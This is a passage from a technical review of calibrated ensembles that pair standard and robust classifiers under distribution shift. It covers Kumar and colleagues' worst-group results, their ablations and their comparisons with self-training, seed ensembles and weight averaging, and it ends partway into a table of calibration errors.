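For the three constructed shifts, OOD accuracy means worst-group accuracy. The researchers divide the test examples into groups by label and spurious feature, measure the accuracy in each group, and report the lowest. Suppose a model for Waterbirds is right on 97% of waterbirds over water, 95% of landbirds over land, 80% of landbirds over water and 60% of waterbirds over land. Its worst-group accuracy is 60%, no matter how few of the test examples are waterbirds over land. Its ordinary accuracy would be 70%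 on a test set split equally between the two mismatched groups, landbirds over water and waterbirds over land.

The ensemble's OOD figures in this table come from the supplement by Kumar and colleagues. The last column gives the ensemble's gain over the standard model as a share of the robust model's gain.

| Data set | ID, standard | ID, robust | ID, ensemble | Worst group, standard | Worst group, robust | Worst group, ensemble | Share of gap closed |
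|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 82.9 | 81.5 | 82.8 | 65.5 | 77.4 | 73.2 | 65% |
| Waterbirds | 88.3 | 93.2 | 92.9 | 60.4 | 88.1 | 81.1 | 75% |
| CivilComments | 92.8 | 86.3 | 91.4 | 56.8 | 84.2 | 71.8 | 55% |

On all three data sets, the ensemble's worst-group accuracy lies between those of its members, as predicted. It is below the robust model's by 4.2 points on MNLI, 7.0 on Waterbirds and 12.4 on CivilComments. Whether the ensemble is worth using depends on the data set. On MNLI, its ID accuracy is 0.1 points lower than the standard model's, and its worst-group accuracy is 7.7 points higher. On CivilComments, it has higher ID accuracy than the robust model but much lower worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, the robust model is better on both measures, so combining the two models reduces accuracy and doubles the running cost.

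The ensemble is also slightly less accurate ID than its better member on all three data sets. The theory predicts the opposite if both models are calibrated, their outputs are independent given the label and the classes are balanced. The shortfall of 1.4 points on CivilComments is large enough to suggest that at least one of these conditions fails. The difference between averaging probabilities and adding logits can't explain it, because CivilComments has only two classes and the two rules always predict the same class in that case.

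These results fit the explanation that reversed signals harm the ensemble, but they don't separate that effect from the effect of the robust training method. All three constructed shifts use group DRO as the robust method, and none of the natural shifts do. Group DRO trains a model for its accuracy on the worst group, which is the measure used here, so the robust model has an advantage that the robust models on the other shifts lack.

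The standard model also trails the robust model by much more on the constructed shifts, by an average of 22 points compared with 7 on the natural ones. A very inaccurate member might lower the ensemble's accuracy even if no spurious feature reverses. The evidence from the natural shifts is mixed. On DomainNet, where the standard model is about 32 points behind, the ensemble is less accurate than the robust model, but on ImageNet-R, where the gap is 25 points, it is slightly more accurate. A clean test would use the same two models and vary only how strongly the spurious feature reverses.

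Over all fourteen shifts, the ensemble's OOD accuracy averages 74.7% and the robust model's averages 74.6%. Compared with the robust model, the ensemble loses a total of 23.6 points on the three constructed shifts and gains about 25 on the eleven natural ones. With one more constructed shift of the same kind, the robust model would have had the higher average. The ensemble's advantage over the full set is therefore almost entirely in ID accuracy, where it averages 90.0% against the robust model's 86.9%. The standard model averages 88.6% ID and 64.3% OOD.

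### How many pairs show a trade-off

The method is meant for cases where the standard model is more accurate in-distribution and the robust model is more accurate out-of-distribution. Five of the fourteen pairs don't fit that description.

| Shift | ID, standard and robust | OOD, standard and robust | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 83.9 and 89.2 | ≈55 and ≈87 | Robust on both |
| CelebA | 90.4 and 94.5 | 74.5 and 76.3 | Robust on both |
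| Waterbirds | 88.3 and 93.2 | 60.4 and 88.1 | Robust on both |
| Living-17 | 96.9 and 97.0 | 77.7 and 82.2 | Robust on both, but by only 0.1 points ID |
| ImageNet-V2 | 81.7 and 68.4 | 71.5 and 61.9 | Standard on both |

Living-17 is a borderline case. In their study of feature distortion, Kumar and colleagues reported ID accuracy of 97.1% for full fine-tuning and 96.5% for last-layer training, which would make it a small trade-off. They suggest that DomainNet may show no trade-off because its training set is small. On CelebA, the robust model had extra pretraining that the standard model did not, which may have improved its ID accuracy as well.

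On ImageNet-V2, the "robust" model is zero-shot CLIP. It loses less accuracy under the shift than the fine-tuned model, 6.5 points against 10.2, but it starts 13.3 points lower and so remains less accurate. ImageNet-V2 therefore doesn't show the trade-off, although the same two models show it clearly on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The ImageNet-V2 result still counts in the ensemble's favour, because the ensemble is more accurate than both models on all three shifts and a developer can't know in advance which one will occur.

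These five cases affect the averages. The ensemble's ID gains over the standard model on the natural shifts total 14.1 points across nine test sets, with 11.4 from DomainNet and CelebA, where the robust model alone already beats the standard model. ImageNet-V2 contributes 11.3 of the roughly 25 points in the ensemble's total OOD lead over the robust model.

The next table therefore also gives averages for only the shifts with a true trade-off. These are simple means of the accuracies in the tables above, with each ID test set counted once. Kumar and colleagues did not publish these averages.

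| Average over | ID, standard | ID, robust | ID, ensemble | OOD, standard | OOD, robust | OOD, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 natural shifts (published) | 88.7 | 86.8 | 90.3 | 65.2 | 72.3 | 74.5 |
| The 7 natural shifts with a trade-off (calculated) | 87.9 | 83.5 | 88.3 | 62.6 | 69.6 | 71.5 |
| All 14 shifts (published) | 88.6 | 86.9 | 90.0 | 64.3 | 74.6 | 74.7 |
| The 9 shifts with a trade-off (calculated) | 87.9 | 83.6 | 88.0 | 62.3 | 72.1 | 71.7 |

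On the seven natural shifts with a trade-off, the ensemble's ID lead over the standard model shrinks from 1.6 points to 0.4, while its OOD lead over the robust model shrinks only from 2.2 points to 1.9. It meets both conditions of the strict criterion on six of the seven, and on STL it falls 0.2 points short on ID accuracy. The main claim therefore holds on natural shifts in a more modest form. The ensemble keeps the standard model's ID accuracy without adding much to it, and slightly improves on the robust model's OOD accuracy.

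Two of the seven trade-offs are very small. The standard model's ID lead is 0.2 points on Cropland and 0.6 on iWildCam. Without these two, the ensemble's ID lead over the standard model is only about 0.1 points, and its OOD lead over the robust model is 1.7 points.

With the two constructed shifts that have a trade-off, MNLI and CivilComments, included, the ensemble is on average 0.1 points ahead of the standard model ID and 0.4 points behind the robust model OOD. These averages obscure its large loss on CivilComments.

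Before deployment, a developer can identify some of the pairs that have no trade-off, because the robust model will usually be the more accurate of the two on the ID validation data. Using the robust model alone would have been the right choice on Waterbirds. Compared with the ensemble, it would have lowered ID accuracy by 2.0 points on DomainNet and raised OOD accuracy by about one point. On CelebA, it would have lowered OOD accuracy by 1.3 points, which is within the spread between runs. On these data sets, adding the second model doubles the compute for little benefit.

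### Comparison with self-training

Before calibrated ensembles, one remedy for the trade-off was self-training on another model's predicted labels. Xie and colleagues' *In-N-Out* applies it to inputs that come with metadata. The standard model, which receives the metadata, first predicts labels for a large set of unlabelled ID inputs. A second network is pretrained, like the robust model described earlier, to predict the metadata from the inputs. It then trains on both the true and the predicted labels, without receiving the metadata as an input.

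The idea is to pass on the standard model's ID accuracy without its reliance on metadata. The standard model is normally the more accurate of the two on ID inputs, so its predicted labels should be good there.

Kumar and colleagues compared the two methods on all three data sets that Xie and colleagues had used. They used three training runs of each single model. The figures after ± measure spread, but the paper does not define them, so they may be standard deviations or confidence intervals.

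| | Standard | Robust | Self-training | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland, ID | 95.3 ± 0.0 | 95.1 ± 0.1 | 95.3 ± 0.2 | 95.6 ± 0.1 |
| Cropland, OOD | 85.6 ± 5.8 | 89.8 ± 0.4 | 90.6 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.8 |
| LandCover, ID | 76.9 ± 0.3 | 72.7 ± 0.2 | 77.0 ± 0.4 | 77.2 ± 0.2 |
| LandCover, OOD | 55.7 ± 1.1 | 60.4 ± 1.1 | 61.0 ± 0.7 | 60.8 ± 0.8 |
| CelebA, ID | 90.4 ± 0.5 | 94.5 ± 0.2 | 93.1 ± 0.2 | 94.5 ± 0.5 |
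| CelebA, OOD | 74.5 ± 0.6 | 76.3 ± 1.2 | 78.7 ± 0.7 | 77.6 ± 1.2 |

According to the paper's abstract, the ensemble outperforms the earlier state of the art both ID and OOD. These figures support the ID claim, although only the 1.4-point lead on CelebA is clearly larger than the spread. OOD, the ensemble leads self-training by 0.7 points on Cropland but trails it by 0.2 on LandCover and 1.1 on CelebA. Average OOD accuracy over the three datasets is 76.8% for self-training and 76.6% for the ensemble, which is best read as a tie.

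CelebA is also the dataset where the trade-off is absent, which may explain why self-training does worst there on ID data. Self-training uses labels predicted by the standard model, which is 4.1 points less accurate than the robust model on CelebA's ID data. The self-trained model falls between the two, at 93.1%. The ensemble doesn't need the standard model to be more accurate on ID data, and it matches the robust model's 94.5%.

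The comparison leaves out the strongest version of *In-N-Out*, which adds a further round of self-training on unlabelled data from both distributions. Kumar and colleagues excluded it because their setting assumes that no OOD data are available, and they point out that self-training could also start from a calibrated ensemble. That assumption does not fully hold for these three data sets, since the robust models had already seen unlabelled OOD inputs in pretraining. But combining the models requires no more unlabelled data, and most of the fourteen shifts had no extra unlabelled set for self-training.

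Self-training has the advantage of producing a single network. Kumar and colleagues also think it might remove the trade-off when a spurious feature reverses, which the ensemble fails to do, but they did not test this.

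## Experiments that isolate the effect of calibration

The ensemble's results on the fourteen shifts could come from calibration, from using two models instead of one, or from pairing a standard model with a robust one. Kumar and colleagues tried to separate these causes with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a method and leave the rest unchanged.

### Six ways to combine the same models

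Kumar and colleagues combined each pair of models in two ways, by averaging probabilities and by adding logits. They tried both with raw outputs, with calibrated outputs, and with raw outputs weighted by a tuned mixing coefficient α. For the tuned versions, they tested every α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the ID validation examples, which the calibrated versions also use to fit their temperatures. Tuning ensemble weights this way is called stacking, and it has a good record in prediction competitions.

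The means below come from the accuracies for each data set that Kumar and colleagues give in their supplement.

| Combination | Mean ID accuracy | Mean OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, no calibration | 89.4% | 73.1% |
| Logits, no calibration | 89.5% | 72.8% |
| Probabilities, tuned α | 90.1% | 71.8% |
| Logits, tuned α | 90.3% | 72.1% |
| Probabilities, calibrated | 90.0% | 74.7% |
| Logits, calibrated | 90.0% | 74.4% |

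All six rows use the same trained models. For averaged probabilities, calibration raises accuracy by 0.6 points ID and 1.6 points OOD. Tuning α gives slightly higher ID accuracy than calibration, but lower OOD accuracy than no adjustment.

Averaging calibrated probabilities beats adding calibrated logits by only 0.3 points OOD on average, and the gain comes from two data sets, ImageNet-R (4.2 points) and DomainNet (1.7). Over the other twelve shifts, adding logits is better by a total of 1.3 points. On the four tasks with two classes, the two rules give identical accuracies unless α is tuned, as they must mathematically.

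### Where the gain from calibration comes from

A mean over fourteen shifts can hide large differences between them. The next table gives OOD accuracy for averaged probabilities, with worst-group accuracy for the three constructed shifts. The last column gives results for the sum of logits with a tuned α.

| Shift | No calibration | Calibrated | Gain | Tuned α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.9 | 81.1 | +14.2 | 88.1 |
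| DomainNet | 78.7 | 86.1 | +7.4 | 86.3 |
| LandCover | 59.5 | 60.8 | +1.3 | 58.7 |
| iWildCam | 65.3 | 66.3 | +1.0 | 66.0 |
| MNLI | 72.4 | 73.2 | +0.8 | 68.0 |
| CelebA | 76.9 | 77.6 | +0.7 | 77.5 |
| Living-17 | 81.8 | 82.2 | +0.4 | 80.8 |
| Cropland | 90.9 | 91.3 | +0.4 | 87.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.5 | 77.9 | +0.4 | 64.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 52.0 | 52.3 | +0.3 | 47.9 |
| Entity-30 | 64.6 | 64.7 | +0.1 | 64.6 |
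| CIFAR-10 to STL | 87.2 | 87.3 | +0.1 | 85.7 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 73.4 | 73.2 | −0.2 | 73.6 |
| CivilComments | 76.0 | 71.8 | −4.2 | 60.3 |

The gains add up to 22.7 points, and 21.6 of those (95%) come from Waterbirds and DomainNet. The other twelve shifts together gain 1.1 points, because the loss on CivilComments cancels most of the small improvements on the others. The median gain is 0.4 points.

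The gains are small but consistent. Calibration helps on twelve of the fourteen shifts, or in eleven of twelve cases if the three ImageNet shifts again count as one. If gains and losses were equally likely, calibration would help in at least eleven of twelve cases only about 0.3% of the time. So calibration probably helps a little on most of these data sets, although many of the individual gains are smaller than the spread between training runs.

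Calibration can change the ensemble's label only on inputs where the two models disagree, because if both predict the same class, their average predicts it too, whatever the temperatures. Even when they disagree, the label changes only if the disagreement is close enough for a change of scale to reverse the outcome.

Waterbirds and DomainNet are also two of the data sets without a trade-off. On Waterbirds, calibration raises the ensemble's accuracy from 90.1% to 92.9% ID and from 66.9% to 81.1% OOD, much closer to the robust model's 93.2% and 88.1%. Before calibration, the robust model had an ECE of 14.8% on ID data. With an accuracy of 93.2%, its mean confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most 6.8 points, so at least some of the error must have been underconfidence. Correcting that underconfidence would give the robust model more influence in the ensemble.

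On CivilComments, calibration has the opposite effect. It raises the ensemble's ID accuracy from 90.4% to 91.4% but lowers its worst-group accuracy by 4.2 points. Both changes bring the ensemble closer to the standard model, which has the higher ID accuracy of the two models.

DomainNet and CelebA follow the same pattern as Waterbirds. On all four data sets where calibration changes ID accuracy by a point or more, it moves the ensemble towards whichever model is better ID, as expected when each model's confidence is matched to its ID accuracy. This improves OOD accuracy when the same model is also better OOD, but can reduce it when the other model is.

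LandCover and iWildCam are better examples of what the method is meant to do. Both have a trade-off, and on both the standard model was much more overconfident than the robust one before calibration. Calibration raises the ensemble's OOD accuracy by 1.3 points on LandCover and 1.0 points on iWildCam, and changes ID accuracy by 0.2 points or less. On LandCover, this moves the ensemble's OOD accuracy from just below the robust model's to just above it.

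Calibration makes a clearer difference under the strict criterion, which requires the ensemble to match or beat the better model both ID and OOD. The uncalibrated average meets this criterion on six of the eleven natural shifts, and the calibrated average meets it on nine. The three additional shifts are LandCover, Living-17 and CelebA, though some of these changes are only a few tenths of a point.

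### Why tuning for ID accuracy favours the standard model

When an ensemble adds logits, tuning and calibration choose from the same family of ensembles. Dividing the standard model's logits by T_std and the robust model's by T_rob before adding them ranks the classes in the same order as a weighted sum with

α = T_rob / (T_std + T_rob),

where α is the standard model's share. For example, T_std = 2 and T_rob = 1 give α = 1/3. Apart from the steps of 0.1, the two procedures differ only in how they choose this number. Tuning takes the α that gives the most correct answers on ID data, while calibration looks at each model separately and matches its confidence to its accuracy. The difference in mean OOD accuracy is 2.3 points in favour of calibration (74.4% against 72.1%).

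An invented example shows why tuning does worse. Suppose the models disagree on 55 of 500 ID validation pictures, and the standard model is right on 40 of these and the robust model on 15. On 500 OOD pictures they disagree on 100, with the standard model right on 35 and the robust model on 65. If confidence does not help predict which model is right, the best choice on ID data is α = 1, which ignores the robust model. Compared with using the robust model alone, this gains 25 correct answers ID but loses 30 OOD, and the loss could not be detected with any amount of ID data.

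Tuning a sum of logits favours the model with higher ID accuracy, which is by definition the standard model when there is a trade-off. The experiments fit this explanation. On CivilComments, the tuned sum scores 92.7% ID and 60.3% OOD, close to the standard model's 92.8% and 56.8%, while an untuned sum scores 90.4% and 76.0%. On Waterbirds, where the robust model has higher ID accuracy, the tuned ensemble matches the robust model exactly on both ID and OOD accuracy.

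Chance also affects the choice of α. With 500 validation examples, one image changes accuracy by 0.2 points, which equals the difference in ID accuracy between the two Cropland models. The tuned ensemble's OOD accuracy on Cropland has a spread of 5.7 points between runs, almost the same as the standard model's 5.8, while the calibrated ensemble's spread is 0.8. Tuning probably gave the standard model most of the weight in at least one run.

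Grouping the shifts by whether they have a trade-off shows where each procedure works. The table gives mean OOD accuracy.

| Shifts | Robust model alone | Average, no calibration | Average, calibrated | Sum of logits, tuned α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 natural shifts with a trade-off | 69.6 | 71.0 | 71.5 | 67.8 |
| MNLI and CivilComments | 80.8 | 74.2 | 72.5 | 64.2 |
| 4 shifts where the robust model is better on both | ≈83.4 | 76.1 | 81.8 | 83.2 |
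| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9 | 73.4 | 73.2 | 73.6 |
| All 14 | 74.6 | 73.1 | 74.7 | 72.1 |

On the seven natural shifts with a trade-off, plain averaging beats the robust model by 1.4 points, and calibration adds 0.5. Tuning α does 3.2 points worse than plain averaging. When the robust model is better on both kinds of data, tuning works best of the three methods, because the model with higher ID accuracy is then also the better one OOD.

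Over all nine shifts with a trade-off, the calibrated and uncalibrated ensembles both average 71.7% OOD accuracy. Calibration is therefore not the main reason the ensemble does well in the cases it was designed for. It helps more when the two models' confidences are on very different scales, as on DomainNet, where the uncalibrated ensemble scores about 8 points below the robust model.

### Pairs of the same kind

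Two models of any kind may do better together than one alone, so Kumar and colleagues also tested pairs of standard models and pairs of robust models, all calibrated. They used only six data sets because these tests require several trained models of each kind.

| Average over | ID, two standard | ID, two robust | ID, mixed pair | OOD, two standard | OOD, two robust | OOD, mixed pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
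| All 6 shifts (published) | 90.7 | 89.7 | 91.8 | 68.8 | 76.2 | 76.5 |
| Entity-30, STL and LandCover, which have a trade-off | 89.9 | 85.4 | 89.4 | 67.6 | 69.8 | 70.9 |
| DomainNet, Living-17 and CelebA, which do not | 91.7 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 70.1 | 82.6 | 82.0 |

The mixed pair has the highest published mean accuracy on both in-distribution and OOD data, but its OOD mean is only 0.3 points above that of a pair of robust models. It is more accurate than the robust pair on three of the six data sets, by up to 2.2 points (on STL), and less accurate on the other three, by up to 1.4 points (on DomainNet).

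The case for mixing is stronger where there is a trade-off. The mixed pair beats two robust models by 4.0 points ID and 1.1 points OOD. Compared with two standard models, it loses 0.5 points ID and gains 3.4 points OOD. It keeps the ID accuracy of one standard model but not the extra accuracy a second one would add, so a developer who is willing to run two models and cares only about ID accuracy would do better with two standard models.

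On the three shifts without a trade-off, the mixed pair is 0.4 points more accurate in-distribution than two robust models but 0.7 points less accurate out-of-distribution, so there is little reason to include the standard model in these cases.

The pairs of robust models are a weak control on Entity-30, STL, DomainNet and Living-17, where the robust model is a last layer trained on frozen features. Fitting such a layer by log loss is a convex problem, so training it twice from different random seeds should give nearly the same classifier. On STL, two robust models together score 92.0% ID and 85.1% OOD, the same as one alone. A harder test would pair robust models built on different pretrained networks, which could make different errors.

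### Models that differ only by random seed

The most common kind of neural network ensemble trains one architecture several times with different random seeds. Kumar and colleagues note that calibrating the members had not helped such ensembles in earlier work, although it helps theirs. The reason is that networks trained in the same way tend to be overconfident by similar amounts, so they need similar temperatures. If two models have the same temperature T, their combined logits are

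f₁(x)/T + f₂(x)/T = (f₁(x) + f₂(x))/T,

which ranks the classes in the same order as before. Calibration then changes no labels at all. If the ensemble averages probabilities instead, the result is the same with two classes, while with more classes a shared temperature can still change some labels. A standard and a robust model often need different temperatures, which changes how much influence each has.

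The theory in Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, concerns the confidence of the ensemble itself. Let c be the class that an ensemble of M models predicts for an input x. No member gives c a higher probability than it gives its own top class, so

(1/M) Σₘ Pₘ(c | x) ≤ (1/M) Σₘ maxⱼ Pₘ(j | x).

The left side is the ensemble's confidence and the right side is the members' average confidence. We can average both sides over a data set. If each member's mean confidence equals its accuracy, the right side becomes the members' average accuracy. If the ensemble's mean confidence also equals its accuracy, the ensemble cannot be more accurate than its members are on average.

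This only rules out having calibrated members, a calibrated ensemble and a gain in accuracy all at once. An ensemble of calibrated models can still be more accurate than its members, but it is then underconfident. To see how underconfidence arises, suppose two calibrated models each have a constant confidence of 80% on a task with two equally common classes, and their errors are independent. They agree on 68% of inputs, where the ensemble's confidence is 80% but its accuracy is 0.64/0.68, or 94%. On the rest, its confidence and accuracy are both 50%. Overall, its accuracy is 80% but its mean confidence is only 70%.

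ID-calibrated ensembles use the matching rule, so the inequality applies to them. Over the twelve ID test sets, the members' accuracies average about 87.8% and the ensemble's average 90.0%. If the members' temperatures also calibrate them on test data, the ensemble's mean confidence must be at least two points below its accuracy. Wu and Gales recommend calibrating the ensemble's final prediction instead of its members. For a mixed pair, a developer could do both, because applying one more temperature to the combined output doesn't change the predicted labels.

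### Are seed ensembles more robust than one larger model?

Ensembles of this kind usually lose less accuracy under shift than their individual members do, which might suggest that combining models itself makes them robust. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* by comparing ensembles with single models of different sizes. They trained ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, with five seeds each, and formed ensembles from four of the five models. The comparison included 137 single models for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. The OOD data included re-collected test sets, images from another source and artificially corrupted images.

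The ensembles were more accurate than their members, but their OOD accuracy was about what a single model with the same ID accuracy would have, so they had no effective robustness. Abe and colleagues found the same for calibration error and two other measures of the quality of the predicted probabilities, and also for ensembles of different architectures.

They also examined whether the members' disagreement carries special information about OOD inputs. For a model with class probabilities pⱼ, they measure uncertainty by U = 1 − Σⱼ pⱼ², which is zero when one class has all the probability. The ensemble's uncertainty splits exactly into two parts:

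U(ensemble) = average U of the members + variance of their probabilities,

with the variance summed over classes. Two models that output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) have uncertainties of 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. Their mean output is (0.7, 0.3), with an uncertainty of 0.42, and the difference of 0.08 is the variance.

The variance among the ensemble members' predictions is usually higher on OOD data. But when Abe and colleagues compared ID and OOD inputs with the same average member uncertainty, the variance was nearly the same. The members disagree more on OOD data because each of them is less certain there.

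A larger network can provide the same benefit as an ensemble. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and one wider network had almost the same Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label. The wider network also improved over a single ResNet-18 on most of the inputs where the ensemble did.

These findings contrast with those of Lin and colleagues, who got large OOD gains from two seeds on MultiColorMNIST. Abe and colleagues used test sets that were not built to contain many separate spurious features and are closer to the data that developers work with.

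Kumar and colleagues' results for pairs of the same kind of model are consistent with Abe and colleagues' result. On the three shifts with a trade-off, adding a second standard model to the first raises mean ID accuracy by 0.6 points and OOD accuracy by 1.3. Adding a robust model instead raises ID accuracy by only 0.1 points but OOD accuracy by 4.7, and this gain in effective robustness comes from the kind of model added. Abe and colleagues used ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, so their result doesn't conflict with this one.

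### Overconfidence in an averaged network

Lin and colleagues separately tested whether overconfidence harms a combination of models. They studied WiSE-FT, the weight-space ensemble of zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP, and found that the fine-tuned model was badly overconfident under distribution shift. On ImageNet-A, its mean confidence was above 70%, but its accuracy was 37%.

Their voting theory predicts that overconfidence in one model harms the ensemble. In the earlier example with two invariant and three spurious features per model, suppose one model is so overconfident that each of its votes counts more than five times as much as a vote of the other. That model then decides every input unless its own votes tie. With a shift of p = 0.9, the ensemble's error rises from 2.7% to 6.5%. This is still below the 13.5% error of one model alone, because the other model can break ties.

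Temperature scaling cannot correct this problem directly, because it rescales only the final logits, while WiSE-FT averages the weights of every layer. Lin and colleagues instead changed how they fine-tuned the model. Label smoothing replaces the training target of 1 for the true class with a lower number, such as 0.9, and spreads the remainder over the other classes. Mixup trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions. Both techniques discourage extreme probabilities. Balanced averaging, or BANG, fine-tunes the model with one or both of them and then averages its weights with those of the zero-shot model.

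With both mixup and label smoothing, BANG raised mean accuracy on five shifted versions of ImageNet from 63.0% to 64.9%, while accuracy on ImageNet itself fell from 81.7% to 81.6%. The largest gain was 6.0 points on ImageNet-A, where the overconfidence was severe. With mixup, varying the strength of label smoothing between 0.05 and 0.20 changed mean OOD accuracy by only about 0.1 points.

These results are harder to interpret than Kumar and colleagues' calibration ablation. Temperature scaling leaves each member's predicted labels unchanged, so any difference between the calibrated and uncalibrated ensembles must come from the members' confidence. Label smoothing and mixup change both the fine-tuned model's confidence and which answers it gets right. To separate the two effects, Lin and colleagues tried other ways of altering the training images, which did not reduce overconfidence.

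| Change to fine-tuning | Mean OOD accuracy, fine-tuned model alone | Mean OOD accuracy, averaged with the zero-shot model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 63.0% |
| Flipped images | 53.3% | 63.1% |
| Rotated images | 53.3% | 63.1% |
| Altered colours | 54.2% | 63.4% |
| Label smoothing | 54.3% | 63.9% |
| Mixup | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Mixup and label smoothing | 56.6% | 64.9% |

The most useful comparison is between altered colours and label smoothing, the one of the two that reduces overconfidence. The two fine-tuned models are almost equally accurate OOD, but the averaged model is 0.5 points better with label smoothing. Adding label smoothing to mixup makes the fine-tuned model 0.2 points worse and the averaged model 0.2 points better. Both comparisons support a small benefit from better confidence that is separate from the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Mixup improves the fine-tuned model by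 3.0 points and the averaged model by only 1.7, so the improvement in the fine-tuned model could explain the averaged model's whole gain.

Lin and colleagues also counted the inputs on which the zero-shot model was right, the fine-tuned model was wrong and the averaged model was right. These made up 10.6% of the OOD data with WiSE-FT and 13.4% with BANG. The increase fits the explanation that averaging corrects a fine-tuned model's mistakes more easily when that model is less confident. It probably doesn't come from having more mistakes to correct, because BANG's fine-tuned model makes fewer mistakes overall.

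Lin and colleagues then scaled down the original fine-tuned model without retraining it. Reducing the share of its last layer alone left mean OOD accuracy at 63.0%. Reducing its share in every layer raised the mean to 64.1%, which they describe as nearly matching BANG, though the increase is 1.1 points compared with BANG's 1.9.

Even those 1.1 points are not clear evidence about calibration. The averaged weights were (1 − α) times the zero-shot weights plus α times the fine-tuned weights, so varying α is the same as changing the mixing coefficient in WiSE-FT. Lin and colleagues also chose the best α between 0.2 and 0.5 separately for each OOD data set, which requires OOD labels. The test shows the fine-tuned model had too much influence under shift, but a developer with only ID data could not have found the better values this way.

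## Measurements of calibration under shift

An ID-calibrated ensemble applies temperatures fitted on ID data to every input, including OOD ones. Both of its models are usually overconfident on OOD data, because a shift lowers their accuracy more than their confidence. The ensemble can still be more accurate than either model, since its labels depend on the models' relative confidence on each input. Calibration and accuracy under shift are therefore partly separate goals.

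### Early tests with artificial shifts

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured calibration on test data shifted by increasing amounts. They compared an ordinary network, the same network after temperature scaling on ID data, an average of ten networks trained from different random weights, and several approximately Bayesian methods, which average predictions over many plausible settings of the weights. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they distorted the test images in 16 ways, each at five strengths.

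All the methods had similarly low ECE under weak distortions, but the ECE of the temperature-scaled network rose considerably as the distortions grew stronger. Temperature scaling was still better than no calibration, but averaging ten networks worked better, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help under medium and strong distortions, which suggests that the ensemble's size alone does not explain its advantage. Abe and colleagues later found no such advantage at equal ID accuracy.

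On one data set, temperature scaling made the network's Brier score worse under shift. The task was to predict clicks on online advertisements, and Ovadia and colleagues created the shift by replacing some of the categorical inputs with random values.

Accuracy on ordinary test data was also a poor guide to the quality of the probabilities under shift. On handwritten digits, one Bayesian method was the least accurate on the ordinary test set but had by far the best Brier score when the digits were strongly rotated or moved sideways. It lost that lead on larger data sets, where the ensemble usually did best.

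### Eight tasks with real-world shifts

Much of the later work on calibration under shift also used artificially corrupted images. Roschewitz and colleagues instead chose eight image tasks, four of them medical, with more realistic shifts.

| Data set | Task | Classes | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | Kind of animal | 17 | Other subtypes |
| Entity-30 | Category of object or animal | 30 | Other subtypes |
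| iWildCam | Animal species | 182 | New cameras |
| DomainNet | Object shown | 345 | Photographs to clip art, infographics, paintings and drawings |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour in a tissue image | 2 | New hospitals, different staining |
| CXR | Disease in a chest X-ray | 2 | Other scanners and patients |
| RETINA | Grade of diabetic eye disease | 5 | Other countries and equipment |
| EMBED | Breast density in a mammogram | 4 | Other scanners |

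They trained 420 models. Some started from random weights and used one of six architectures, and others were fine-tuned from large pretrained networks such as CLIP. They compared five training methods: ordinary log loss, label smoothing, entropy regularisation (which rewards a network for spreading its probability over the classes), those last two together, and focal loss (which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently).

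After training, they applied several calibrators, including temperature scaling, isotonic regression and energy-based calibration. Isotonic regression fits a rising curve from confidence to accuracy. Energy-based calibration computes a separate temperature for each input from the overall size of its logits.

Without a calibrator, the networks trained from random weights with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On Living-17 and Entity-30, their ECE was half that of ordinary training. Neither technique did this consistently on its own. The training methods produced similar accuracy despite these large differences in calibration. Once Roschewitz and colleagues applied a calibrator, no training method consistently beat the ordinary loss.

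Fine-tuned pretrained networks were much better calibrated under shift than networks trained from random weights. Size doesn't explain the difference, because pretraining improved calibration even between networks of the same size, and larger networks trained from random weights tended to be worse calibrated. Pretraining also raised accuracy.

Density-aware calibration, a more elaborate method, adjusts the temperature according to how far an input's features are from those of known examples. It did not reliably help. It improved calibration substantially on the mammograms, made it worse for some calibrators on Camelyon17, and had little effect on Living-17, Entity-30 and the chest X-rays.

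### Adding a few unrelated images

The most effective change for single models was to add a small number of unrelated images to the calibration data. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures for all eight tasks, including the medical ones, and found that about one texture for every ten ID validation images worked well. The textures belong to none of the classes, so each texture's target is an equal probability for every class. Fitting the temperature then penalises confident predictions on textures.

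Suppose a two-class model has a gap of 4 between its logits on every input and is right on 90% of ID inputs. Minimising log loss on ID data gives a temperature of T = 1.82 and a confidence of 90%. If we add one texture for every ten ID images, with a target of 50% for each class, the best confidence falls to (10 × 0.9 + 0.5) / 11, or 86.4%, with T = 2.17. The model is then underconfident by 3.6 points on ID data, but if accuracy drops to 80% under a shift, it is overconfident by 6.4 points instead of 10.

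In the experiments, calibrators that used textures had the lowest errors under shift on all eight tasks, but substantially higher errors on ID data on some tasks. Plain temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as energy-based calibration, which was designed for shifted data and also uses unrelated images. When all the calibrators used textures, the differences between them were not statistically significant.

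This technique needs no data from the shifted distribution the model will be used on, so a developer could use it with a calibrated ensemble. But it won't necessarily make the ensemble more accurate. If the textures raise both models' temperatures by the same factor, an ensemble that adds logits predicts the same labels as before.

### Calibration errors of the standard and robust models

Kumar and colleagues measured ECE for both members of their ensembles after calibrating them on ID data. ECE averaged 1.6% for the standard models and 2.3% for the robust ones on ID test data. On OOD data, it averaged 11.3% for the standard models and 6.8% for the robust ones. The following table gives OOD figures in per cent, with worst-group accuracy for the last three shifts.

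| Shift | Standard: accuracy | Standard: confidence | Standard: ECE | Robust: accuracy | Robust: confidence | Robust: ECE |
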